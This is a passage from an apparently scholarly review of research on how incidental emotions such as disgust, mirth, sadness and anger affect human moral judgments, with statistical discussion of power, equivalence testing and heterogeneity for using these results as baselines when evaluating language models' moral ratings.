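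Landy and Goodwin think this problem affects almost all of the experiments, because the experimenters deliberately exposed people to something unpleasant without warning, and participants might reasonably feel mistreated. Olatunji and colleagues' ice-water result fits this suspicion, since making people hold a hand in ice water also gives them reason to resent the experimenter, without disgusting them.

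One partial remedy is to use pictures in which nobody misbehaves, such as those of rotting animals or insects on food. Case, Oaten and Stevenson did this in two experiments, with 63 and 82 participants, and found effects of 0.05 and 0.17. Those samples were too small to detect a small effect reliably. Landy and Goodwin also recommend asking participants afterwards whether the material or the experimenter annoyed them.

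They call 0.11 a plausible upper bound on the amplification effect because of this confound, but that claim is too strong. They give good reasons to suspect that disapproval inflated the results, but they don't measure by how much. Other faults, such as unreliable ratings and methods that cause only mild disgust, can make the effect look smaller. Sampling error alone allows an average of up to 0.19.

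Tests of language models can have the same confound. A passage about an unflushed toilet describes someone's bad manners as well as something disgusting. A model that judges the next story harshly may be continuing the passage's critical tone rather than responding to the disgusting content. A comparison passage about rudeness without filth would help separate these explanations.

### The 2015 exchange

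Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, who had used the foul spray and the filthy desk, objected in the same journal. In *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*, they treated the meta-analysis as support for their work but rejected what Landy and Goodwin inferred from it. Landy and Goodwin (2015) defended their inferences in a two-page reply, *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

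The overall average effect in Landy and Goodwin's meta-analysis has the sign that Schnall and her coauthors predicted in 2008, and it is statistically significant before any correction. But at 0.11, it is far smaller than the 0.75 that Schnall's team had found with the spray, and experiments as small as theirs could not have reliably detected it. Landy and Goodwin could not test the 2008 finding that the effect depends on attention to bodily sensations, because too few studies had measured such attention. The later experiments by Johnson, Wortman and colleagues did not support that finding.

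The conclusions are harder to judge because they concern more than disgust. Schnall and her coauthors wrote in 2008 that in moral judgment "most of the action is in the quick, automatic, affective evaluations" people make. Landy and Goodwin reply that an effect of 0.11 explains only 0.3% of the variation in people's moral judgments. They say this undermines what is arguably the best evidence that feelings cause moral judgments, but cannot settle the wider debate about emotion and reason.

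The 0.3% figure is a good reason not to use these experiments to support a strong theory of emotion, but it is much weaker evidence against the theory itself, because it depends on how strongly the experimenters disgusted people. A faint smell might barely affect people's moral judgments even if revulsion at the act itself affected them a great deal. Landy and Goodwin accept that feelings the experimenters did not measure, such as anger, could account for most of emotion's influence on moral judgment.

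Some evidence about disgust at the act itself counts against the theory. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's opinions about the right choice depended more on which option they thought would cause the least harm than on whether they felt more disgust or sympathy.

On the narrower question of incidental disgust, Landy and Goodwin have the better case, and it has become stronger since 2015. The bitter-drink replications, the experiments by Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, and the online study of recalled disgust had 3,047 participants in total, compared with 4,884 in the 50 experiments originally pooled. All of them found average effects near zero, so including them would probably lower the pooled estimate.

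### A larger estimate from 2025

The average effect of 0.40 from Salvo and colleagues seems to contradict this, but it measures something different from Landy and Goodwin's. Of the 101 studies that Salvo and colleagues pooled, 40 measured how easily people are disgusted in general, rather than inducing disgust in an experiment. Those 40 had an average effect of 0.54. The outcomes also included political orientation, religiosity and attitudes to other groups, as well as judgments of particular acts.

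The 61 studies of temporary disgust are a closer match, but their average of 0.30 is still almost three times 0.11. One likely reason is that Salvo and colleagues searched only for peer-reviewed work in English, which excluded unpublished studies like those that had averaged 0.03. Their list of included studies also lacks the bitter-drink replications and the 2016 experiments by Johnson, Wortman and colleagues, though both had appeared before the search ended in October 2021.

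Salvo and colleagues report no evidence of publication bias, but their test was poorly suited to finding it because they applied it to all 101 studies together. Studies of general disgust sensitivity tended to find larger effects and also had more participants, averaging 279 compared with 115 for studies of temporary disgust. This could hide the pattern the test is meant to detect, in which small experiments report the largest effects. Salvo and colleagues did not report an average effect corrected for publication bias.

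The pooled results for different methods do not suggest a general effect of disgust either. Sensory methods such as tastes, smells and pictures had an average effect of 0.41, but dirty or polluted surroundings had an effect of 0.05, and cleansing tasks had none. The average effect was 0.43 in Western countries and 0.06 in Eastern ones, though this comparison includes the studies of disgust sensitivity.

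*Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, a set of university lecture notes from 2024–25, compares the two meta-analyses and concludes that Landy and Goodwin are roughly right. The notes advise students not to rely on the 2008 experiments for now, but still cite a 2019 paper by Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel to support the view that disgust sometimes influences some moral intuitions. According to the notes, a small effect on considered judgments might also hide a larger one on immediate intuitions.

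### People who are easily disgusted

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, pooled 512 results from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23, or a d of about 0.47. The association was stronger for disgust at sexual matters.

This evidence is much firmer than that from the experiments, but it supports a different claim, because a correlation cannot show that disgust makes people harsh. Landy and Goodwin point out that the influence could run the other way. Someone who strongly disapproves of people who do not wash or clean up after their dogs may notice such things more often, and so feel disgusted more often. Politics could also explain part of the link, because conservatives tend to be more easily disgusted than liberals and, in some circumstances, more punitive.

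Disgust may not have a special link to moral judgment either. The four studies in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* provide evidence that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that sensitivity to disgust predicts judgments that have nothing to do with morality. Some people may simply react more strongly to everything and choose more extreme ratings.

Strohminger warns against using a lasting emotional trait to infer the effect of a passing emotion, because there is very little evidence that the two have comparable effects on moral judgment. Even if being easily disgusted did make people judge more harshly, briefly smelling something bad might not. The correlation of 0.23 therefore can't replace an experimental result when an evaluator adds an irrelevant disgusting passage to a model's prompt. It would be a more suitable reference for testing whether, when a model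 plays many different characters, the more easily disgusted ones also judge more harshly.

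## Is the evidence better for emotions other than disgust?

The evidence for other emotions is no better than the evidence for disgust, and much of it comes from small samples. Several teams have repeated the best-known disgust experiments with many more people, but the best-known experiment on amusement had 79 participants and appears never to have been directly replicated. Later studies using other methods have produced conflicting results on whether amusement makes people more or less willing to break a moral rule.

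### A comedy clip and the footbridge

On Greene's theory, most people refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge because the thought repels them. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2006), in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment*, reasoned that a pleasant feeling from another source might dull this reaction. They showed 41 people five minutes of comedy from *Saturday Night Live* and 38 others a documentary about a Spanish village. Afterwards, 10 of the 41 comedy viewers called pushing appropriate, compared with 3 of the 38 documentary viewers, so the odds of that answer were 3.8 times as high after the comedy. The clip made no significant difference to answers about diverting the trolley with a switch, where the theory predicts little aversion to overcome.

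So few people chose to push that the size of the effect is almost unknown. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 3.8 runs from just under 1 to about 15, and a ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and would not have been if one more comedy viewer had refused to push.

The experiment also could not show whether any good mood would have the same effect. Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer addressed this in *Divergent effects of different positive emotions on moral judgment* (2011) by comparing mirth with elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone do good. Mirth made people more permissive about breaking moral rules, while elevation made them less permissive. Valence had no apparent influence of its own. If they are right, positive emotions have no single effect that an evaluator could look for.

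A refusal to push is also ambiguous. Someone may refuse because killing breaks a moral norm, because the number of lives saved matters little to them, or because they prefer not to intervene in anything. The CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction) estimates these three tendencies separately by comparing a person's answers across different versions of a dilemma. *Effects of incidental emotions on moral dilemma judgments* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2018) used it in six experiments with 727 participants. Happiness made people less sensitive to moral norms and left the other two tendencies unchanged, which fits the comedy result.

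In *How Do Incidental Emotions Shape Our Moral Judgments?*, Düzgün and Bahçekapılı applied the same model to 261 people who had watched videos inducing mirth, disgust, elevation or no particular emotion. Mirth made people more sensitive to norms, and elevation had no significant effect. The study is a conference poster with about 65 people per group, so it deserves less weight than the six experiments. But it tests the same two positive emotions as Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer did, and supports neither of their results.

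Psychologists disagree about the CNI model too. Baron and Goodwin rejected it in 2020, criticising its assumptions and dilemmas and arguing that its results depend on how researchers specify it. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues replied in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (2020) that they had misunderstood key parts of the model.

### The wording of the question

Pastötter, Gleixner and colleagues at Regensburg University in Germany found in *To push or not to push?* (2013) that rewording the question could reverse the effect of mood. They played 400 people either Mozart's *Eine kleine Nachtmusik* or Barber's mournful *Adagio for Strings*, then described the footbridge case. They asked half whether it was appropriate "to be active and push the man", and the other half whether it was appropriate "to be passive and not push the man".

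People who had heard Mozart were more willing to push than those who had heard Barber when asked the active question (d = 0.50), but less willing when asked the passive one (d = 0.57). A second experiment, with 360 people, added a neutral group who listened to Kraftwerk's "Pocket Calculator". The reversal appeared again, and the wording made no difference in the neutral group.

Pastötter and colleagues conclude that a good mood supports whatever thought the question brings to mind, and a bad mood undermines it. More simply, happy people said yes more often, and a general readiness to agree would produce the same pattern. Neither explanation is specific to morality. Anyone who averaged over the two questions would find almost no effect of mood.

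These samples are much larger than the comedy experiment's, and the answers to the active question give its finding some support. In the second Regensburg experiment, the happy group was more willing to push than the neutral group, with a d of 0.38. That is roughly half the effect in the comedy experiment, where the ratio of 3.8 corresponds to a d of about 0.7.

The evidence still calls for caution, because the reversal seems to rest on these two experiments from a single laboratory. The second experiment compared happy and sad people with neutral ones under both wordings, and all four differences were significant, with effects between 0.37 and 0.51. With 60 people in each group, a true effect of 0.4 would reach significance only about six times in ten, so getting four significant results out of four took some luck.

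### Anger, sadness and unpleasant pictures

Theory gives more reason to expect an effect on moral judgment from anger than from a general bad mood. Horberg, Oveis and Keltner (2011), in *Emotions as Moral Amplifiers*, argue that each emotion strengthens particular moral judgments, depending on the appraisals at its core. Anger typically involves the thought that someone is to blame. If that thought outlasts its cause, a person who is still angry about a parking ticket should be more inclined to blame and punish a stranger.

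The evidence for other emotions is mixed. Seidel and Prinz used music to make people angry or happy. The angry listeners judged wrongdoing more severely, while the happy listeners' judgments of it did not change. In the experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, neither anger nor sadness significantly affected responses to moral dilemmas. Both results can be true, since anger may make someone quicker to condemn a thief without changing their answer to the footbridge dilemma. The dilemma experiments were also too small to rule out modest effects. They averaged 121 people each, and splitting that many people into two groups gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about half a standard deviation.

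Angry people are also more aroused (more alert and worked up) than calm ones, and arousal alone might draw attention to whatever is wrong with an act. To separate arousal from valence, psychologists at the University of Granada showed 67 students pleasant, unpleasant or neutral pictures. The students then judged the acceptability of ten acts on a 9-point scale, and afterwards rated the pleasant and unpleasant pictures as about equally arousing. Eight of the acts were ones on which a separate group of students had disagreed, with average ratings near the middle of the scale.

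For those eight acts, acceptability averaged 5.51 after pleasant pictures, 5.11 after neutral ones and 4.52 after unpleasant ones. The gap between pleasant and unpleasant pictures was large (d = 1.02) and arousal cannot explain it, which suggests that valence matters. But with only 22 or 23 people per group, the confidence interval for d runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. The difference between unpleasant and neutral pictures just missed significance (p = 0.054), and arousal could have contributed to it, because the neutral pictures were less arousing. For the worst act, however, students were harsher after pleasant pictures than after neutral ones, but that result comes from a single story and may be chance.

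### Helping and giving

Researchers have more data on how emotions affect behaviour. *The Impact of Incidental Emotion on Prosocial Behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of how unrelated emotions affect actions that benefit others, pooled studies because their results were inconsistent. Other meta-analyses cover single emotions. Fan and Cheng (2026), in *The relationship between sadness and prosocial behavior*, combined 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found that sadder people were slightly more helpful (r = 0.13, or a d of about 0.26). Tang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The association between guilt and prosocial behavior*, found that making people feel guilty also had a small positive effect, and that they were more willing to help the person they had harmed. That guilt is not incidental, because it concerns the person who receives the help.

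Both teams used a p-curve, a check on whether significant results include more very small p-values than chance would produce, and concluded that publication bias did not cause the effects. A p-curve can show that at least some of the effects are real, but not that the averages are the right size, because a real effect of 0.1 can look like 0.26 if the weakest results stay unpublished.

The most consistent results come from *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion*, which compares an uplifting video about kindness with an equally entertaining one about athletes. Across seven studies, the kindness video raised people's stated willingness to give to charity by 0.47 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.55. Four studies with real money found an increase of 0.31. Results in every study shifted in the same direction. But the video shows people being generous, so viewers may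 be copying their example regardless of what they feel. The video might also increase giving without changing how people judge wrongdoing such as theft.

These effects are all hard to apply to a language model's ratings. Sadness may make people more generous without changing how they judge other people's conduct, as the dilemma experiments suggest. An evaluator could compare a model's donations in a game with the results on giving, but would need a different reference for the model's judgments.

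### Hurry, distraction and reflection

Experimenters have tried to briefly change how people think as well as what they feel. Greene's theory also predicts that people will be more willing to sacrifice one person for many when they think carefully, and less willing when they rely on intuition. To test this, researchers have limited people's time, tired them out, told them to reflect, or asked them to memorise patterns of dots while judging a dilemma.

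Across 68 such studies with 14,003 participants, the average effect was in the predicted direction but tiny (g = 0.06, interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). It was 0.03 among studies that used only dilemmas like the footbridge, which should suit the theory best. Correcting for missing studies with trim-and-fill lowered the overall estimate to −0.02. PET-PEESE, which tends to overcorrect, lowered it to −0.11.

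*Intuitive deontology?* (2025) pooled a larger set of 139 studies and did find a significant effect. People who relied on intuition were more likely than those who reflected to follow the rule rather than save the most lives (odds ratio 1.18, interval 1.10 to 1.26). If half of the people who reflect refuse to push, that ratio implies about 54% of those who rely on intuition will refuse.

The two results look contradictory but are very close. An odds ratio can be converted to d with

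$$d = \ln(\text{OR}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi},$$

which gives 0.09 for the larger collection, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.13. That overlaps most of the range from 0.00 to 0.12. The meta-analyses disagree about whether the effect is distinguishable from zero, but both imply that it is very small. An experimenter would need nearly 4,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.09.

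### Do brief changes of situation matter?

Knobe (2024) argues in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments* that psychologists have drawn the wrong lesson from results like these. When inducing an emotion barely changes people's judgments, they conclude that emotion does not matter, and they draw the same conclusion about reasoning when encouraging reflection has little effect. Knobe proposes that both results occur because people's judgments are stable, so a few minutes of almost any intervention will hardly change them.

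Emotion could still matter over a longer period. Knobe gives the example of a philosopher whose emotional dispositions led to an interest in philosophy. A random person given those emotions for one day would not start philosophising. Similarly, years of being easily angered might shape someone's view of punishment even if one angry afternoon did not.

The manipulations may have been too weak to affect moral judgment. In the second Regensburg experiment, happy and sad people ended up only one point apart on a 9-point scale of how pleasant they felt. But some null results are harder to explain this way. The bitter drink disgusted people strongly and still left their moral judgments almost unchanged, as Knobe's account predicts.

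The Regensburg results are a more serious problem. If they are right, mood affects judgments, but the direction depends on the question. Knobe's claim is best read as describing typical effects, with exceptions possible.

Knobe also admits that the argument leaves researchers without a good method. If brief manipulations do not work, the alternative is to compare people with different lasting dispositions, and such correlations may not reveal causes.

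### Football results and judges

Court decisions provide a test outside the laboratory, because a football result has nothing to do with the merits of a case. Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, examined 1.5 million decisions by American judges over three decades. Immigration judges granted asylum 1.4 percentage points more often the day after their city's professional football team won than the day after it lost. District judges, who sentence people for federal crimes, imposed prison sentences 0.6 percentage points less often. Bad weather had the opposite effect to a win.

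The effect is very small. Immigration judges grant about 39% of petitions on average, so a rise of 1.4 percentage points corresponds to a d of about 0.03. A laboratory study would need nearly 40,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting it. The result fits Knobe's view that brief changes "don't usually do much", but it also shows that a small effect can matter when professionals decide who may stay in a country.

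It is less certain that the judges' moods were responsible. Nobody measured their moods, and a match could also affect lawyers or applicants. Chen and Loecher found that the effect on asylum decisions fell mainly on applicants without lawyers, so lawyers' moods are an unlikely explanation, but applicants' moods remain a possible one. Among district judges, the effect appeared only in those born in the state where they now live. This suggests that the effect came from the judges, because lawyers' and defendants' moods should not depend on where a judge was born.

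The sentencing result, however, has changed over time. An early analysis found no comparable effect on sentences. A later working paper by Chen and Loecher reported that sentences were 0.6% longer after a loss, while the 2025 article reports how often judges imposed prison rather than the length of sentences. The asylum result has stayed at about 1.4 or 1.5 points and is more dependable.

### What could serve as a reference

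The table shows the pooled and field results on a common scale. A positive number means a change in the direction researchers predicted or, for sadness, towards more helping.

| Influence | Outcome | Effect (d) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental disgust | Moral judgments | 0.11 before correction | 50 experiments |
| Distraction, time pressure, fatigue or prompts to reflect | Choices in dilemmas | 0.06 | 68 studies |
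| Intuition rather than deliberation | Choices in dilemmas | 0.09 | 139 studies |
| Home team's win rather than loss | Asylum decisions | 0.03 | Three decades of court records |
| Sadness | Helping and giving | 0.26 | 41 studies |
| Video about kindness | Real donations | 0.31 | 4 studies |

No finding about amusement, elevation, sadness or anger is firm enough for an evaluator to say which way a model's moral ratings should move. The experiments on positive emotions contradict one another, and the evidence on anger is too limited. Even to test for the better-supported mood effect from Regensburg, the evaluator would have to copy the wording of the question exactly.

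The firmest result is a rough limit on the size of these effects. On average, hurrying, distracting or coaching people shifts their choices in moral dilemmas by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and Landy and Goodwin's estimate for disgust is similar. If a similar instruction or an unrelated sad passage moved a model's answers by half the human standard deviation, the model would probably be less stable than people. For the sad passage, this assumes that sadness affects people about as much as the influences whose effects researchers have pooled.

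The limit does not apply to Saim and Jiang's test, because "Out of anger" changes the story and not the judge's situation. Knobe's argument concerns people who answer the same question in different circumstances. Tests that change the text can be compared with a much larger literature on framing, such as describing an outcome as lives saved or lives lost. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on how such wording affects moral judgments. That literature could provide a reference for a model's sensitivity to wording, but not for its response to an emotion.

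## How many people, and how much variation, must a baseline cover?

Four people are too few for most comparisons with a model. If people vary as much as Saim and Jiang's four annotators did, measuring an average shift to within a fifth of a point would take about 24 people. Detecting an effect as small as Landy and Goodwin's estimate for disgust takes about 2,600 people. Even a large sample is not enough if the true effect changes with the scenarios, the method or the population.

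### The margin of error on four annotators

Saim and Jiang report their annotators' averages without a margin of error. The intervals below are a new calculation from their published table. Negative emotions shifted the four annotators' averages by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. The mean is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{-0.26 + 0.31 + 0.08 + 0.85}{4} = 0.245.$$

The standard deviation of the four shifts is 0.466, so the standard error of the mean is 0.466/√4 = 0.233. In a large sample, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors to either side. With four people the multiplier is 3.18, because four numbers give only a rough idea of how much people vary. The interval is therefore

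$$0.245 \pm 3.18 \times 0.233 = -0.50 \text{ to } +0.99.$$

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Measure | Annotators' mean | 95% interval | Models inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive shift | +0.20 | −0.17 to +0.57 | Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash |
| Negative shift | +0.245 | −0.50 to +0.99 | All except Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B |
| Positive minus negative | −0.04 | −0.94 to +0.85 | Qwen-3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash |

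Five of the seven models have negative shifts that are indistinguishable from the human average, given the annotators' data. Llama-3.1-8B's shift, at −0.52, is only just distinguishable, while Qwen-3-8B clearly differs from the human average on all three measures. The case for an alignment gap is therefore good for Qwen-3-8B, fair for Llama-3.1-8B and weak for most of the others.

The other five may still respond differently from people. The interval for negative emotions includes GPT-5.1's −0.24, but it also includes +0.90, so the human average could be far from GPT-5.1's value. With so few annotators, nearly any moderate shift would count as compatible with human judgment.

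The comparison is also uneven, because the models' averages cover 4,678 situations and the annotators' cover 100. Llama-3.1-8B's shifts under negative emotions have a standard deviation of 2.29, so its average on a random 100 of the 4,678 situations could easily fall between about −0.97 and −0.07. For GPT-5.1, the range is only about −0.40 to −0.08. Comparing each model with the annotators on the same 100 situations would remove this source of error.

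These intervals are for the average person, and the range for one more person is much wider. Judging by the first four annotators, a fifth annotator's average shift under negative emotions could plausibly be anywhere between −1.4 and +1.9, a range that includes the average shifts of all seven models. Qwen-3-8B differs from the human average, but an individual person might still respond as it does.

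All of this assumes the four annotators are roughly a random sample of the people the evaluator cares about. If they were colleagues in one laboratory, the interval describes people like them and could be too narrow for anyone else.

### Why 1,200 ratings are not 1,200 observations

The annotators produced 1,200 ratings. Each shift compares two ratings, so there are 400 shifts for each kind of emotion. If one person's shifts had a standard deviation of 1.5 around that person's average, and all 400 shifts were independent, the standard error would be 1.5/√400 = 0.075. The interval for negative emotions would then run from +0.10 to +0.39, and five models would be outside it instead of two.

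That calculation is wrong because the shifts come in four clusters. Annotator 4 tended to raise ratings under negative emotions, so after a few dozen of this person's ratings, the next one adds little information about people in general. A better model splits each shift into parts:

$$\text{shift}_{ps} = \delta + a_p + b_s + e_{ps}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the average shift, $a_p$ is how far person $p$ tends to depart from it, $b_s$ is how far situation $s$ does, and $e_{ps}$ is everything else. Statisticians call $a_p$ and $b_s$ random effects, because they treat the people and situations in a study as draws from larger populations. With $P$ people who all rate $S$ situations, the squared standard error of the average shift is

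$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{P \times S},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one of the parts.

Only more people can shrink the first term. If the four annotators had rated all 4,678 situations, the annotators' part of the standard error would have fallen from 0.23 to 0.22. Forty people rating ten situations each would have reduced it to about 0.10 with the same total of 400 ratings. The intervals in the table omit the middle term, so they apply only to these 100 situations. An interval for everyday situations in general would be somewhat wider.

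The middle term matters more in psychology experiments, which often use only a few stories. Ghelfi and colleagues had 1,137 people taste a drink and judge the wrongdoing in the same six stories. One of their regressions used 5,502 ratings from 933 of these people, with random effects for people, stories and laboratories. Differences between people accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings, differences between stories for 5%, and differences between laboratories for almost none. Because one person's ratings resemble each other to that extent, the 5,502 ratings carry about as much information about the drinks as 3,200 independent ones.

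That regression allows some stories to seem worse than others, but it assumes that the drink has the same effect on all of them. Ghelfi and colleagues had planned to let the effect vary between stories, but dropped this when the calculation failed to converge. The assumption may be false, since in the first hypnosis experiment the disgust word raised ratings of one story by 24 points and had no effect on another. Ghelfi and colleagues also analysed each story separately, and found none of the six in which the bitter drink led to harsher judgments than both water and punch. But if the effect of disgust depends on the story, six stories are a small sample no matter how many people read them.

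### How many people a small effect needs

Power is the chance that a study will find a significant result if the effect is real. For two separate groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each for 80% power at the usual 5% threshold is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because $d$ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample. An effect of 0.5 needs 63 people per group and an effect of 0.2 needs 393. For an effect of 0.11, the formula gives

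$$n = \frac{15.7}{0.11^2} \approx 1{,}300,$$

which agrees with Landy and Goodwin's figure of 1,299. For 90% power they calculate 1,738 per group, or 3,474 in total.

The bitter-drink replications had 1,137 participants, compared with 54 in the original study. Split into three groups, that is about 379 per group, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.2. If the true effect of the bitters were 0.11, the replications would have had only a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Their nonsignificant result was therefore likely whether the bitters had a small effect or none.

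An evaluator needs fewer people if each person judges in both conditions, because a severe judge is severe in both and the severity cancels out when the ratings are compared. If a person's ratings in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.7, about 390 people could be enough to detect an effect of 0.11. But people who judge the same story twice may guess what the experimenter expects. A compromise is to have each person rate some stories with an emotion and different ones without it, and to swap the two sets for half of the people.

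### Showing that a difference is small

A nonsignificant difference between a model and people could mean that they are similar or that the study was too small. An equivalence test distinguishes between these possibilities. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then tests whether the difference is significantly below the top of the margin and whether it is significantly above the bottom. The evaluator concludes that the model and people are practically equivalent only if both one-sided tests are significant.

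Ghelfi and colleagues compared bitters with water and estimated an effect of 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.08. Their margin was 0.30 in either direction. The estimate was 2.4 standard errors below +0.30 and 4.9 above −0.30, so both tests succeeded. They would also have succeeded with a margin of 0.24, but not with 0.20. So anyone who thinks an effect of 0.2 would matter cannot treat the bitters as having no effect.

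Saim and Jiang's four annotators are too few for any model to pass such a test if the margin is 0.30 points on the 7-point scale. Passing requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely within the margin. With four annotators, this interval extends 0.55 points to either side, so even a model whose shift exactly equalled the annotators' average would fail. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true match, the evaluator would need about 23 annotators if their shifts have a standard deviation of 0.466. But that standard deviation is estimated from only four people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.74. The number of annotators needed could therefore be anything from fewer than ten to nearly 300, so a pilot study with a few dozen people would be a sensible first step.

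Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" test instead checks whether the original study could have detected an effect as small as the one in the replication. The name comes from an analogy with an astronomer who reports a planet. If a bigger telescope shows that anything there must be too faint for the first telescope to have seen, the original report loses its support, even if something is there.

The test starts from the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting, as Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan did with the cleanliness experiments. In the original bitter-drink experiment, 15 people drank bitters and 21 drank water, which gives a standard error of

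$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{21}} \approx 0.34.$$

A study has 33% power when the true effect is about 1.5 standard errors, which is roughly 0.5 for the original experiment. Ghelfi and colleagues' exact figure is 0.53. Their estimate of 0.10 is more than five of its own standard errors below that, so the original experiment was too small to provide much information about an effect of this size.

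The two tests can disagree, as they did for politically conservative participants. The original experiment included so few conservatives that it had only 33% power to detect an effect of 0.94. The replications' estimate of 0.21 was significantly smaller than that (p = 0.036), but they could not show that the true effect was within 0.30 of zero (p = 0.41). The original finding about conservatives has therefore lost its support, but the true effect remains almost unknown, so an evaluator has no human standard to compare a model with.

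### When the true effect varies

So far the calculations have assumed one true effect that every study tries to measure. The results of Landy and Goodwin's 50 experiments varied too much for that. The usual check is Cochran's Q,

$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(d_i - \bar{d})^2}{v_i},$$

where $d_i$ and $v_i$ are again each study's effect and sampling variance, and $\bar{d}$ is now weighted by $1/v_i$ alone. If sampling error were the only reason for differences, Q would on average equal its degrees of freedom, the number of studies minus one. Landy and Goodwin's Q is 143.66 on 49 degrees of freedom.

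I² turns this into the share of the observed variation that sampling error does not explain:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q - 49}{Q} = \frac{143.66 - 49}{143.66} \approx 66\%.$$

I², the share of the observed variation between studies that is not due to sampling error, depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the true effects vary, so it is easy to misread as a measure of the effects' variation alone. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.16, I² would be about 32% for experiments with 74 people and about 72% for experiments with 400, because larger experiments have less sampling error.

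The standard deviation of the true effects, τ (tau), is more useful to an evaluator because it is in the same units as d. The published figures give two rough estimates of τ: about 0.28, calculated from Q and the sample sizes, and about 0.16, calculated from the 95% interval for the average (0.04 to 0.19). The estimates may differ because sample sizes alone do not give each study's exact sampling variance, especially where participants judged in more than one condition.

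With τ, an evaluator can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall:

$$0.11 \pm 2.01\sqrt{\tau^2 + 0.038^2}.$$

The 0.038 is the standard error of the average, and 2.01 is the multiplier for 50 studies. The interval is −0.22 to 0.44 with the smaller τ and −0.46 to 0.68 with the larger one. Both include zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the true effect of disgust would be to make people more lenient in 25% to 35% of new experiments like these.

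The average effect is 0.11, but people in a new experiment might show an effect as low as −0.2 or as high as 0.4, depending on its materials. A human-like model therefore need not show an effect close to 0.11. An evaluator could call a model's response unlike any expected from people only if the effect fell outside that range and the model's test resembled the human experiments.

However, some of the apparent variation in true effects may come from selective publication. By a rough calculation, the five largest effects account for about two-fifths of Q, and all five come from experiments with fewer than 80 people. Publication bias also leaves behind small experiments with large effects. If it did so here, the prediction interval is too wide as well as centred too high.

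Results vary less among experiments that follow the same procedure. Ghelfi and colleagues compared a bitter drink with water in 11 studies and report an I² of 11% and a τ of 0.09. The prediction interval is still wide, from −0.17 to 0.38, because uncertainty about the average effect adds nearly as much to its width as τ does. Among conservatives, τ was 0.73, but that estimate comes from five studies, one of which had only eight conservatives, so it is very weak evidence about whether the effect really varies.

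Replication Index's tutorial *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) works through four meta-analyses whose conclusions change once the reader accounts for heterogeneity. It points out that psychologists mostly pool conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different procedures and measures, so the true effect is likely to vary between studies.

### Sites, countries, designs and analyses

An evaluator who uses a human result as a baseline usually changes the population, the materials and the analysis at once. Large projects have tried to measure how much each change matters.

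*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Innes-Ker and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Each experiment was run in about half of the samples. The results varied very little with the order of the tasks or with whether people took part in a laboratory or online. They also differed little between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) cultures and those from less WEIRD ones. The size of an effect depended more on which finding was being tested than on who took part or where.

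This supports using a direct replication from another country as a reference. It helps less when a researcher turns an experiment with a foul smell into a paragraph of text, because that changes the design. *Competition and moral behavior* isolated the effect of changing the design. It pooled 45 experimental designs, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. Participants were randomly assigned to designs, so differences between populations could not explain differences in results. One of the two analyses also treated the data from every design the same way. The I² values for the two competition rows in this table are calculated from the published Q.

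| Studies | What differed between them | Q (degrees of freedom) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitters against water | Mainly the site | 11.03 (10) | 11% |
| Incidental disgust | Methods, stories, populations and analyses | 143.66 (49) | 66% |
| Competition | Design and analysis | 181.1 (44) | 76% |
| Competition, same analysis throughout | Design | 161.5 (44) | 73% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies differ in size. Even so, the last row shows that researchers who set out to test the same hypothesis on the same pool of people got results that varied far more than chance would explain.

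Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared the sources of variation across 86 projects. Seventy of these repeated a study at many sites, 11 tested one hypothesis with several designs, and five gave the same data to several teams of analysts. Differences between populations were relatively small. Differences due to design and to analysis were each at least as large as sampling error. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that there were few projects of the last two kinds and that the estimates are very uncertain.

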